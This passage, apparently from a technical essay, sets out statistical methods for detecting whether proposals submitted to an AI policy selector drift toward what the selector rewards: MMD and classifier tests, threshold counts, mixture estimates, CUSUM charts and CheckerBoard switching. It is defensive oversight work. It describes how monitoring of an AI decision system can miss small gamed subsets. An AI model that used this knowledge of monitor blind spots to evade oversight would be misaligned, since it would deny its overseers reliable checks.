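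Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared collections directly. Their version uses a language model's internal activity to mark which of about 61,500 labelled ideas appear in each text, then subtracts each idea's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. On a similar scale, its top five differences averaged 0.75 for descriptions of films from different genres and 0.8 for answers in different tones. These differences were large and known, and drift may be subtler. All the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, so a long road plan would need splitting.

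An uneven mix of topics can mislead this kind of software. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks, which seem like a partisan subject in Congress partly because some states have more public land. The paper's method compares texts within each topic and gives rare topics more weight. In a test on bill summaries where the relevant topics were scarce in one collection, it scored 0.73 for similarity to the true answers, while the standard method scored 0.38.

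For a proposal pool, this correction can remove too much. If proposers switch from speed bumps to roundabouts because the selector keeps choosing roundabouts, the change of topic is the drift, and comparing roundabouts only with roundabouts would hide it. A government should run the comparison with and without the correction.

### Keeping the selector out of the coding

A language model could code the substance and save those 670 hours, but the selector itself would be the worst choice because it would repeat its own mistakes. If certain phrases lead it to misjudge a toll contract as easy to cancel, they will raise the score and also change the code for reversibility.

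Suppose half the plans in each sample are irreversible. The model correctly labels 90% of them in the reference sample but only 70% in the pool, where authors have learned to use reassuring language. The measured share of irreversible plans will fall from 45% to 35%, though the true share is the same in both samples.

A different company's model may not be independent enough. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that language models' scores for Swedish fellowship applications from 1994 had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with average expert scores. This is consistent with the models sharing a taste, although the experts may also have weighed things that were not in the text.

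Models do better on narrow factual questions. Thorne and colleagues used three models to judge whether a review mentioned a particular flaw, and two agreed perfectly with a person on a sample of 50. But when Zhong, Zhang and colleagues compared reviews of two airlines, their AI coder found that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common for one airline, while human coders found a difference of 16 points. Part of that gap may arise because the AI coder used the same texts that had suggested the difference.

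A reasonable compromise is to use a model unrelated to the selector for most of the coding and have people code a few hundred randomly chosen proposals from each sample. The human codes need to come from both samples because the risk is that the model's error rate differs between them. For who gains power and whether a policy is reversible, I would rely on the human codes, even if that means a smaller sample.

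### A fixed list with room for discovery

The government should write down the main features it will track, and how it will measure them, before it sees the pool of proposals. Otherwise officials who like the selector could report the features that didn't change, and its opponents could report the ones that did.

Testing a long list of ideas for change creates false alarms. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of testing 10,000 ideas when only 100 have really changed. At the usual 5% threshold, about 495 of the other 9,900 will seem to have changed by chance. Even if the test finds all 100 real changes, 83% of the reported changes will be false. Carlson's solution is to control the number of false findings across the whole set, using methods that belong with the significance tests. The software and settings can still be public in advance,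 since fixing the procedure doesn't determine what it will find.

A short fixed list of features can't detect a kind of proposal that nobody foresaw. Proposers who learn what is on the list may also leave those features alone and change others. To keep the list from them, the government could give a dated copy to an outside auditor and publish it only after the round closes.

One way to find features that are not yet on the fixed list is to divide both samples at random into two halves, as Zhong, Zhang and colleagues did. Software and human readers search the first half for differences, and coders then check the most promising ones on the second. Human checks confirmed 13 of the 21 promising descriptions that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues selected. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones,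 so they suit the search better than the check. If the search finds, for example, that proposals increasingly give private companies the right to set prices, human coders should verify this in the second half, and the feature should then go on the fixed list for the next round.

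## Testing whether the pool differs from the reference sample

Two samples of proposals will differ a little even if nobody is writing for the selector, because different people wrote them. A two-sample test gives a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. A government should calculate the power before it treats a non-significant result as reassuring, because a test with low power will usually miss a real difference.

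### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

If software can tell pool proposals from reference proposals better than chance, the two samples differ. The test has four steps.

1. Take equal numbers of proposals from the pool and the reference sample, and split each group at random into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to guess which sample a proposal came from.
3. Have it guess the source of every proposal in the second halves, which it has never seen.
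4. Compare its accuracy with the 50% that guessing would give.

With 1,000 held-out proposals, accuracy above about 52.6% would be significant. The held-out half is essential because a flexible classifier can memorize its training texts and score 100% on them even if the samples don't differ.

A classifier can find combinations of features that nobody listed, such as long horizons with no exemptions. It will also use trivial clues such as dates, names and form headings, so organizers should remove these first.

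The test detects large differences well but small ones poorly. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) compared several tests on images of handwritten digits. One sample of 200 images contained all ten digits, and the other 200 lacked some. With five digits missing, a classifier detected the difference in 97% of 1,000 trials. With only the digit 8 missing, it did so in 9%, and the best of the other tests in 12%. These rates are only slightly above the false alarm rate, which was set at about 5%.

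A missing digit resembles a kind of proposal that people have stopped submitting. If policy texts behave like these images, a government comparing 200 proposals from the pool with 200 from the reference sample would rarely detect that a tenth of the usual ideas were missing.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score k, called a kernel, instead of a trained classifier. The kernel is close to 1 for nearly identical proposals and close to 0 for very different ones. A common choice is exp(−d²/h²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and the bandwidth h sets which distances count as close. With h = 1, the speed-camera and speed-bump plans from the earlier embedding example have a similarity of 0.95, while the speed-camera and bus-fare plans have a similarity of 0.28.

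MMD² = (average k within the pool) + (average k within the reference sample) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If both samples come from the same distribution, pool proposals resemble reference proposals as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² differs from zero only by chance. If average similarity is 0.62 within the pool, 0.60 within the reference sample and 0.59 between the two, then MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.04. A permutation test shows whether that is larger than chance would be likely to produce.

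1. Mix all the proposals together and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
2. Calculate MMD² for these two groups.
3. Repeat this 999 times and count the shuffles that reach at least 0.04.
4. Add one to that count and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

If 12 shuffles reach 0.04, the p-value is 0.013. When the samples don't differ, the labels "pool" and "reference" are arbitrary, so the real value is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 values. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

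More shuffles don't always make the test better at detecting a difference, because the possible p-values come in steps (*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, 2026). With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 5%. With 38, the two smallest are 2.6% and 5.1%, so a test with a 5% cutoff has a false-positive rate of only about 2.6%. Using 999 shuffles avoids the problem.

The bandwidth matters more. In the digit experiment, MMD with a single standard bandwidth detected five missing digits in only 25% of trials, while a version that combined many bandwidths detected them every time. A government should also use all its data, even if one sample is much larger than the other, because *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) found that this improves power. Long embeddings may reduce power, a problem that *On the Decreasing Power of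 Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines.

MMD is best at finding broad, gradual differences. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, note that it might miss subtle or localized ones, and they found no test that was best in every setting. The algebra shows why a small group of strategic proposals is hard to find. If a share α of the pool is strategic and the rest still matches the reference distribution, then

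MMD²(pool, reference) = α² × MMD²(strategic, reference)

The signal in MMD² is proportional to α², so α = 0.5% divides it by 40,000. Chance variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to the number of proposals, so if α is halved, the test needs about four times as many proposals.

### Counting proposals above a high score

The third test ignores most of the pool and looks only at the proposals that the selector might choose.

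1. Divide the reference sample at random into two parts.
2. Run the selector on the first part and find the score that only the top fraction q exceeds.
3. Count how many proposals exceed this threshold in the second part, and in an equal number of proposals from the pool.
4. Calculate z = (pool count − reference count) / √(pool count + reference count). A z above about 1.64 is significant if the government is looking only for an increase.

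The threshold has to come from reference proposals that are not used again in the comparison. If the same 1,000 proposals were used for both, exactly 10 would exceed a top-1% threshold by construction. The test would then ignore sampling error in that count, although another 1,000 blind authors might have produced 6 or 15 such proposals.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, ran a similar count on real policy texts, though they were looking for AI-written text, not writing aimed at a selector. They trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them, then applied it to later texts. Among Swedish motions (policy proposals by members of parliament), it flagged only one from the 2021–22 session, or 0.03%. Because that session predates ChatGPT, they used this figure as the false-alarm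 rate, which is low enough for even a small rise to stand out. In the 2025–26 session, the classifier flagged 6.5% of motions.

### How 50 proposals can fill half the places

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 proposals in a pool are strategic, and those 50 get the highest scores. If q = 1%, the selector draws from the 100 highest-scoring proposals, so half of its candidates are strategic even though 99.5% of the pool hasn't changed.

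The best possible classifier would be right only 50.25% of the time on equal numbers of pool and reference proposals, because it could recognize the strategic proposals but couldn't tell the other pool proposals from reference ones. Counting the proposals that exceed the reference sample's top-1% threshold shows the difference much more clearly. About 15 in 1,000 pool proposals exceed it (10 ordinary and 5 strategic), compared with about 10 in 1,000 reference proposals. With 10,000 on each side, the counts are about 150 and 100.

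The table gives the typical z for several tests. It assumes that the classifier is already trained, that scores follow a bell curve and that strategic proposals score like the rest of the top 1%.

| What the test compares | 1,000 a side | 10,000 a side |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier, against 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average score | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Number above the reference's top-10% threshold | 0.3 | 1.0 |
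| Number above the reference's top-1% threshold | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Only the last test, with 10,000 proposals on each side, would usually detect the drift. A drift check therefore has to examine the top of the ranking, at about the depth from which the selector draws.

The classifier test is weak partly because accuracy is a poor summary of what the classifier found. Suppose it labels 25 of 5,000 held-out pool proposals as "pool" and everything else, including all 5,000 reference proposals, as "reference". Its accuracy is 50.25%, but if the samples didn't differ, all 25 would come from the pool only about once in 33 million tries. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis, 2023) describes a test that can use this information. It learns on half the data to rank items by how likely they are to come from one sample, then compares the ranks in the other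 half, and it can give the highest ranks extra weight. Learning the ranking is hard, because the classifier would have to find 25 strategic proposals among 5,000 without knowing which they were. The selector's own score can serve as the ranking without any training.

Statisticians have studied this problem as the detection of sparse mixtures, where only a small share of a sample has changed. *The Sparse Variance Contamination Model* (Arias-Castro, 2018) considers a small group whose values have a different variance from the rest. When the group is rare enough, a test of the whole sample's variance is powerless even with unlimited data, but tests that examine the extremes can do as well as the best possible test. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) proposes a test for two samples in which a small share of one has shifted upwards. It uses higher criticism,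 which in effect tries many thresholds and picks the one with the most surprising excess of values above it, so it would suit a government that doesn't know how high the strategic proposals score.

The size of the reference sample limits all these tests. If the government compares all 10,000 pool proposals with 1,000 reference proposals, z rises only from 1.0 to about 1.5, and a larger pool would hardly help. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the government needs about 6,300 proposals from the pool and 6,300 reference proposals, not counting those used to set the threshold. At ten hours each, the reference proposals would take 63,000 hours to write. An archive may be the only practical source of so many, but using one risks mistaking background drift for strategic drift.

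A general rule follows from the example. Suppose that for every kind of proposal, the pool share is at most γ times the reference share plus a small amount δ. The selector multiplies any share by at most 1/q, so

chance of choosing that kind ≤ (γ × reference share + δ) / q

In the example, δ is 0.005 and δ/q is 0.5. Ribero and colleagues built a test around the smallest δ that works for a given γ, called the hockey-stick divergence. If this divergence is zero, no kind of proposal is more than γ times as common in the pool as in the reference distribution, as the quantilizer's bound requires. The test must estimate density ratios from the samples, so it still requires a large reference sample.

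### Estimating the strategic share

A significant test shows that the samples differ but not how much of the pool is strategic. One way to estimate this share is to treat the pool as a mixture:

pool = (1 − α) × reference + α × strategic

The government already has reference texts. To learn what strategic texts look like, it can pay people to write proposals that please the selector, giving them only the information that real proposers have. It then finds the α that makes the actual pool most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If R(x) and S(x) are the probabilities of text x under the reference and strategic distributions, this α maximizes

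Σ log[(1 − α)R(x) + αS(x)]

summed over all the texts in the pool. With a single yes-or-no feature, the answer is simple. If 40% of reference proposals, 90% of strategic proposals and 45% of the pool have a cost table, then α is (45 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 10%. With many features, the usual shortcut is to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used this method to estimate how much of the peer review text at AI conferences came from language models. Their reference texts were reviews from before ChatGPT, their AI texts were reviews that GPT-4 wrote when given a paper, and their features were the adjectives in each sentence. They first tested the method on mixtures with known shares of AI text, where its error was below 2.4 percentage points. They then estimated that AI had written or substantially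 modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text, depending on the conference. They found no significant rise in AI text in reviews at the Nature journals after ChatGPT's release.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) extends the method to consumer complaints, job postings and press releases from companies and the United Nations. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers the closest case to a policy menu: American grant proposals, including confidential and unsuccessful ones from two universities. The estimated AI share rose sharply from 2023. Among proposals by the same researcher, those with more AI involvement tended to resemble the agency's recently funded projects more closely. Proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement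 at the National Institutes of Health, but there was no significant link at the National Science Foundation. These are correlations, and using AI to write a proposal isn't the same as writing for an AI selector.

The method's two main sources of error are a reference sample that doesn't match the pool and use on single texts. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran the method on research abstracts from 2021, when the true AI share was practically zero. With one reference for every country and field, the average estimate was 4.4%, and in economics and management it was 17%. Separate references for each country and field made the estimates much more even but left the average at about 4% to 5%. Estimates for single texts are even less reliable. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants,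 the average estimate for human-written texts was 14.9%.

The other source of error is a poor sample of strategic text. When Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's reviews with ones from the older GPT-3.5, their estimate for one conference rose from 10.6% to 16.3%. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) cite two studies that produced estimates of 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts, and they attribute the difference to the models and prompts used. Estimates for a policy menu have the same weakness, because paid writers may try harder than real proposers or guess differently about what the selector rewards. If real proposers make only half the changes that paid writers make, a true share of 10% could be estimated as about 5%.

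Holzwarth and colleagues use a lower limit that needs no strategic sample. If p is the share of reference texts with some feature and s is the share of pool texts with it, then

α ≥ (s − p)/(1 − p)

The limit is a minimum because it assumes that every strategic text has the feature. In the paper's example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts at the end of 2025, compared with an expected 33% without AI, so AI had helped with at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25%, of the abstracts. For the 50 strategic proposals in 10,000, the feature is a score above the top-1% threshold. The pool has 1.495% of proposals above it, compared with an expected 1%, so the limit is (1.495 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 0.5%. This equals the true share because every strategic proposal scores above the threshold.

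In that example, the mixture method would be useless on the text of the whole pool, because an estimate of 4% when the truth is zero is an error much larger than a true share of 0.5%. Among the top 100 proposals, however, the strategic share is 50%, so an error of 4 points matters little. The government should therefore also estimate α for the top-scoring proposals alone. The reference texts for this estimate must be top-scoring too, because good blind proposals share some of the features that the selector rewards. To measure the method's error, the government can run it on a fresh batch of reference proposals, where the true α is zero, and publish that estimate next to the one for the pool.

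### Testing many features

A government that tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to require a p-value below 0.25% for each feature, but this is too strict when features are correlated, as length and the number of cost tables probably are.

A permutation test can allow for the overlap. The government shuffles the labels "pool" and "reference" while keeping each proposal's features together, and records the largest z among the 20 features. After 999 shuffles, it knows how large this maximum tends to be by chance. If only 5% of shuffles produce a z above 2.7, then any feature above 2.7 in the real data has probably changed. The government would need a further correction if it repeated the test every round.

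With hundreds of features, no single change may be large enough to stand out. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* develops the statistician John Tukey's idea of comparing the number of significant results with the number that chance would produce. If 200 independent features have no real changes, about 2 should be significant at the 1% level. If 10 are significant, the excess is 5.7 standard deviations, which suggests that some of the changes are real, even if nobody can tell which. The higher criticism statistic is the largest such excess over a range of significance levels. Features of real proposals aren't independent, so the government should again use shuffled labels to estimate how large an excess chance would produce.

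### Near-copies and shared authors

These tests treat each proposal as separate evidence, but a toll company that submits 50 versions of a scheme has made one decision, not 50. If proposals come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n proposals carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 proposals from consultancies that submit ten each, with a correlation of 0.3, this is about 270. A test that ignores the grouping will raise too many false alarms.

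The remedy is to shuffle whole organizations between the samples, keeping each one's proposals together. If different organizations submit nearly the same text, perhaps because they hired the same consultant, the government can group their proposals by embedding similarity.

Removing the copies would hide how much they raise the company's chance of winning, so the government should report both the count of all proposals and the result of a test that treats each organization as one case.

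### What a non-significant result leaves open

With 1,000 proposals on each side, the threshold count would miss the drift in the main example about three times in four. It could therefore show "no significant drift" even when half the candidates in the pool are strategic.

An upper confidence limit is more useful because it gives the largest strategic share that is still reasonably consistent with the data. For n proposals on each side, the 95% limit is roughly

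upper limit on α = [pool count − reference count + 1.64 × √(pool count + reference count)] / n

This covers only strategic proposals that score above the threshold. Dividing the limit by q gives the largest share of the selector's candidates that could be strategic.

| Above the threshold (pool, reference) | Proposals a side | Upper limit on α | Upper limit on share of candidates, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
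| 10, 10 | 1,000 | 0.73% | 73% |
| 15, 10 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 100% |
| 100, 100 | 10,000 | 0.23% | 23% |
| 150, 100 | 10,000 | 0.76% | 76% |

In the first row, the counts are equal and the test detects no difference, but strategic proposals could still make up nearly three quarters of the candidates. The formula is rough for counts as small as 10, so an exact calculation is safer there. When both counts are 10, the exact 95% limit on the density ratio is 2.3, so top-scoring proposals could be up to 2.3 times as common in the pool as among blind authors' proposals.

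New kinds of proposal need a similar limit. If a kind never appears among 1,000 reference proposals, it could still make up as much as 0.3% of what blind authors write, because a kind that common would be missing from 5% of such samples. Thirty such proposals in a pool of 10,000 are also 0.3%, so the kind might be just as common among blind authors. If it is also missing from 10,000 reference proposals, the limit falls to 0.03%, and its share of the pool is then probably at least ten times its share among blind authors.

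The government can also decide in advance how much drift it will tolerate and collect enough proposals to rule out more. Suppose it accepts a strategic share of up to τ among the candidates. For an 80% chance that the upper limit falls below τ when there is no drift at all, each side needs about

n = 12.4 × (1 − q) / (τ² × q)

proposals. With τ = 20% and q = 1%, that is about 31,000. With q = 10% it is about 2,800, because more reference proposals exceed the threshold and the same share of candidates corresponds to a larger share of the pool. For a government that can collect only a few thousand reference proposals, this is a reason to choose a larger q, in addition to the tighter limit on hidden harm.

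## Tracking change over time and tracing it to the selector

With 1,000 proposals on each side, a test of one round will usually miss a small strategic group at the top of the ranking. Drift over several rounds is easier to detect because small differences in the same direction add up. The timing of a change also helps show whether the selector caused it.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a measurement has strayed from its usual level. Engineers developed such charts for factories, and Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, applied one to English doctors' prescriptions. The rule for detecting an increase is

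new total = max(0, old total + x − (μ + K))

Here x is the latest measurement, μ is the average over a reference period, and K is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in the total. The total starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it reaches a limit H. Walker and colleagues set K at half a standard deviation and H at five. A mirror-image total detects decreases.

Suppose the average time horizon of road plans is 12 years, and monthly averages have a standard deviation of one year. If the average settles at 13, each month adds half a year to the total and the alarm goes off in the tenth month. If it settles at 14, the alarm goes off in the fourth month. A simpler rule that flags only months three standard deviations above normal would have about a 2% chance per month of detecting the shift to 13.

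A government that holds four rounds a year would need two and a half years to collect ten measurements, so it should chart individual proposals. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe the version for yes-or-no outcomes, which hospitals use to monitor surgical complications. With θ₀ as the normal rate and θ₁ as the rate the chart should detect, each case changes the total by

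- ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the event occurs
- ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if it doesn't

If 20% of blind road plans have a thirty-year horizon and the government wants to detect a rise to 40%, each thirty-year plan adds 0.69 to the total and every other plan subtracts 0.29, though the total still can't fall below zero. The total tends to fall while the share stays at 20%, and it rises by an average of about 0.10 per proposal once the share reaches 40%.

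The limit determines the average run length, which is the average number of cases before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. In the road example, a limit of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 proposals on average, and the chart detects a doubling after about 66 proposals. Cordier and colleagues used simulations to set limits for 45 surgeons so that the charts would detect a doubling or halving of serious complications. They reset the total to zero after each alarm and kept monitoring.

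The chart should count a set of near-copies as one proposal, because 50 versions of one thirty-year scheme would add about 35 to the total and set off the alarm on their own. Proposals that arrive together at a deadline have no natural order, so the government should shuffle them before adding them up.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A government that runs an ordinary 5% test on each of ten independent rounds has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The methods in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), which work like a series of bets, stay valid however often someone checks the results.

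Suppose the government starts with an imaginary £1 and bets its whole balance on every new proposal. A thirty-year plan doubles the balance, and any other plan multiplies it by 0.75. If the share of long plans is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the government can't expect a profit. The chance that fair bets turn £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The government can therefore check its balance after every proposal and conclude that the share has risen if the balance reaches £20. If the share has doubled to 40%, reaching £20 takes about 29 proposals.

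The bet works badly when drift starts late. After 500 ordinary proposals, the government has lost nearly all its money, and it would need more than 400 proposals at the higher rate to win back its £1. The CUSUM chart solves this. Its weights of 0.69 and −0.29 are the logarithms of 2 and 0.75, so keeping the total at zero or above amounts to starting again with £1 whenever the old bet has lost money. However, the chart will eventually give a false alarm, and the government can limit only how often that happens.

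Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this approach to measurements with an unknown distribution, which would suit costs and selector scores. Their method starts a new bet at every point in time and combines the results, and it still guarantees a limit on the frequency of false alarms. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) points out that the classic CUSUM is a special case and describes mixing several bets when the size of the change is unknown. For example, a government could bet on rises to 25%, 30% and 40% at once.

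These guarantees all depend on the reference share being right. If blind authors now write long plans 30% of the time, the average multiplier is 1.125, so the bet makes money even if nobody is writing for the selector.

### Fixed, rolling and current references

A fixed early reference makes this problem worse each year, because every change in the world since then shows up on the chart as drift. Seasonal changes can also look like drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish sudden, gradual and incremental drift from recurrent drift, such as the rise in holiday spending. A chart that compares every month with last spring might raise an alarm each winter, when icy roads prompt plans for gritting. Khan and Sadaoui also note that monitoring the data itself is more prone to false alarms than monitoring a model's errors. A drift check has to monitor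 the data, because there are no correct answers from which to measure errors.

Many detectors use a rolling reference, which drops old data as new data arrive. This prevents many false alarms, but it can hide slow drift. If the share of long plans rises by half a point a month, it will always be 3.25 points above the average of the preceding 12 months. An alarm set at five points will never go off, even if the share rises from 20% to 44% over four years.

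Walker and colleagues avoided much of this problem by charting each medical practice's rank among its peers, which removes trends and seasonal patterns that all practices share. One of their measures was how often doctors prescribed an expensive branded contraceptive pill instead of the cheap generic. As most practices switched to the generic, a practice that changed nothing would rank worse. Walker and colleagues still updated the reference average after each alert, using the preceding 12 months.

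The peers for a proposal pool are blind authors writing at the same time, so the government should chart the gap between the pool and the current blind sample. An alarm on this gap doesn't show whether the pool or the blind sample moved. In the main example from Walker and colleagues, the early changes in rank came largely from other doctors changing their prescriptions.

Their system tracked 32 measures in 209 regional health groups, and each group received an average of 2.5 alerts for increases and 2.4 for decreases per month. Walker and colleagues thought this level was appropriate but had not formally assessed how useful the alerts were. A government that tracks 30 features with similar settings should expect alerts most months and should treat each as a reason to investigate.

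### Subtracting background drift

Repeated blind samples also help separate the selector's effect from other causes. Suppose the government measures the share of thirty-year plans in an ordinary competition before it announces the selector, then again in the selector's pool two years later, and collects a blind sample each time.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sample | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
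| Pool | 21% | 41% | +20 points |
| Gap | 1 point | 15 points | +14 points |

The blind authors' six-point increase is an estimate of background drift. Subtracting it from the pool's increase leaves 14 points, which is the change in the gap, or what economists call the difference-in-differences estimate. With 500 proposals in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 22 points.

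The estimate measures the selector's effect only if the pool's share would also have risen by six points without the selector. It would have risen by more if, for example, consultancies write more of the pool than of the blind sample and adopted a writing assistant that tends to produce long horizons earlier than residents did. The estimate would then be too large. If authors in the blind sample have heard of the selector, the estimate will be too small.

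Nobody can observe how the pool would have changed without the selector, but the government can use earlier rounds as a check. It can make the same calculation for two dates before the announcement, when the result should be close to zero. If the result is five points, the two groups were already moving apart, and five of the later 14 points may not be due to the selector.

The result can also depend on whether the government compares changes in percentage points or in proportion to the starting level. If the pool had started at 40%, a rise of as many percentage points as the blind sample's would have taken it to 46%, while the same proportional rise would have taken it to 52%. The government should choose the scale before it sees the results. In the original example, the choice makes almost no difference because the two groups started at nearly the same level.

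The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the density ratio instead, which for long plans is now 41/26, or about 1.6, whatever caused the difference.

The date of a news report can also help show what caused a change. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked word use in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million preprints. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers publicly identified them as words ChatGPT uses unusually often. "Significant", which had received less attention as a marker, kept rising. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline came too early to be caused by the new version of ChatGPT released in May, which other researchers had given as the cause.

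Similarly, if a newspaper reveals that the selector rewards proposals that include maintenance budgets, and these budgets become more common in the next round's pool but not in the blind sample, the article is a likely cause. The word study also supports keeping the list of monitored features secret while it is in use.

### Projecting an earlier trend

A government without a current blind sample can estimate background drift by extending the trend from before the selector. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used this method to study language models' effect on 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They predicted the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain each word from its shares in 2021 and 2022:

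expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × max(2022 share − 2021 share, 0)

A word's excess is its observed share minus its expected share. The formula for the expected share leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's data. If 18% of road plans had a thirty-year horizon in 2021 and 20% in 2022, the expected share for 2024 would be 24%. An observed share of 41% would then mean an excess of 17 points.

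"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The share was 13.6 points higher than expected for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 points higher for a separate set of ten common words. They concluded that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts.

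They also ran the analysis on every year from 2013 to 2023 to see how large an excess can arise without language models. Until 2019, no word's excess was above one percentage point. The pandemic produced larger ones, and 190 words passed their threshold in 2021, compared with 454 in 2024. Almost all the pandemic words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while almost all the 2024 words were about style, and two thirds of the style words were verbs. This difference helps identify the cause, because a new research topic is unlikely to make authors in every field write "delves". A policy pool may not offer such a clear contrast, since an economic crisis and a selector could both make people propose cheaper roads.

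Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, checked this in more detail on 398,296 Korean abstracts. Lee projected trends one to four years ahead within the period before ChatGPT, when the excess should have been zero. The main single-word measure gave false excesses of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, so Lee counted only larger ones as a signal. By 2026 the verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%, an excess of 16.1 points.

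Lee also found that changes in the set of journals in the data, and in the headings of structured abstracts, could make a word seem 30 times too common in a year before ChatGPT. A government that redesigns its submission form between rounds could similarly mistake the form's effect for drift. If the new form has a box for "long-term benefits", more plans will mention them.

A projected trend gets less reliable with time, since people may pick up the style of language models or deliberately avoid it. Holzwarth and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem, fitted a line to five years of data instead of two and estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of help from language models by December 2025. Kobak and colleagues likewise can't distinguish abstracts that a model edited from abstracts whose authors had adopted its words. For a policy pool, a projection is therefore a stopgap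 for the first year or two, and a current blind sample is better evidence.

### Switching what the selector favours

A more direct way to trace drift to the selector is to change what it favours and see whether proposals shift to match. Gower-Winter and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CheckerBoard detection in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. It would apply to the horizons of road plans as follows.

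1. Divide the plans into two regions, such as horizons below and above 15 years. For a fixed period, favour one region, whatever the selector would have preferred.
2. Switch to the other region for the next period, and keep alternating.
3. Within each period, compare the first submissions with the last to see how each region's share has changed.
4. After many periods, test whether regions grew more when the selector favoured them than when it didn't.

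Background drift shouldn't reverse direction at every switch. If long plans become more common for economic reasons, the increase will appear in both kinds of period.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mostly on artificial data. Each run had 100,000 cases with one feature, drawn from 200 clusters. When a case received a certain prediction, the program made its cluster more common, to imitate people responding to success. The detector switched its predictions every 1,000 cases and compared the first and last 100 cases in each period. They ran each setting 50 times and used a significance level of 1%.

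The method usually detected strong feedback but missed weak feedback when the periods were short. When there was no feedback, it still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but a test at the 1% level should give a false alarm in about 1% of runs, so a government couldn't assume the method's p-values are accurate.

Several conditions weaken the method:

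- **A live model makes most of the decisions.** In one set of runs, the method detected feedback every time when it controlled all the predictions. When an ordinary model with a fixed cut-off made a quarter of them, the detection rate fell to 58%, and at half it fell to 4%.
- **The population has already adapted.** Once the live model has pushed the cases into a stable pattern, there is no further change to detect. A government should therefore run the test early.
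- **One class is very rare.** The method failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, although it did well on data about loans and drinking water. The feedback in all three data sets was artificial.
- **Other changes happen at the wrong speed.** If a cluster drifts from one region to another during a period, the method can mistake this for a response. Sudden changes that come more often than the switches also hide real feedback.

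Paired with the fixed cut-off model, an ordinary drift detector called ADWIN outperformed CheckerBoard except when feedback was weakest. But ADWIN can't distinguish feedback from other kinds of drift, and making that distinction is the reason for switching.

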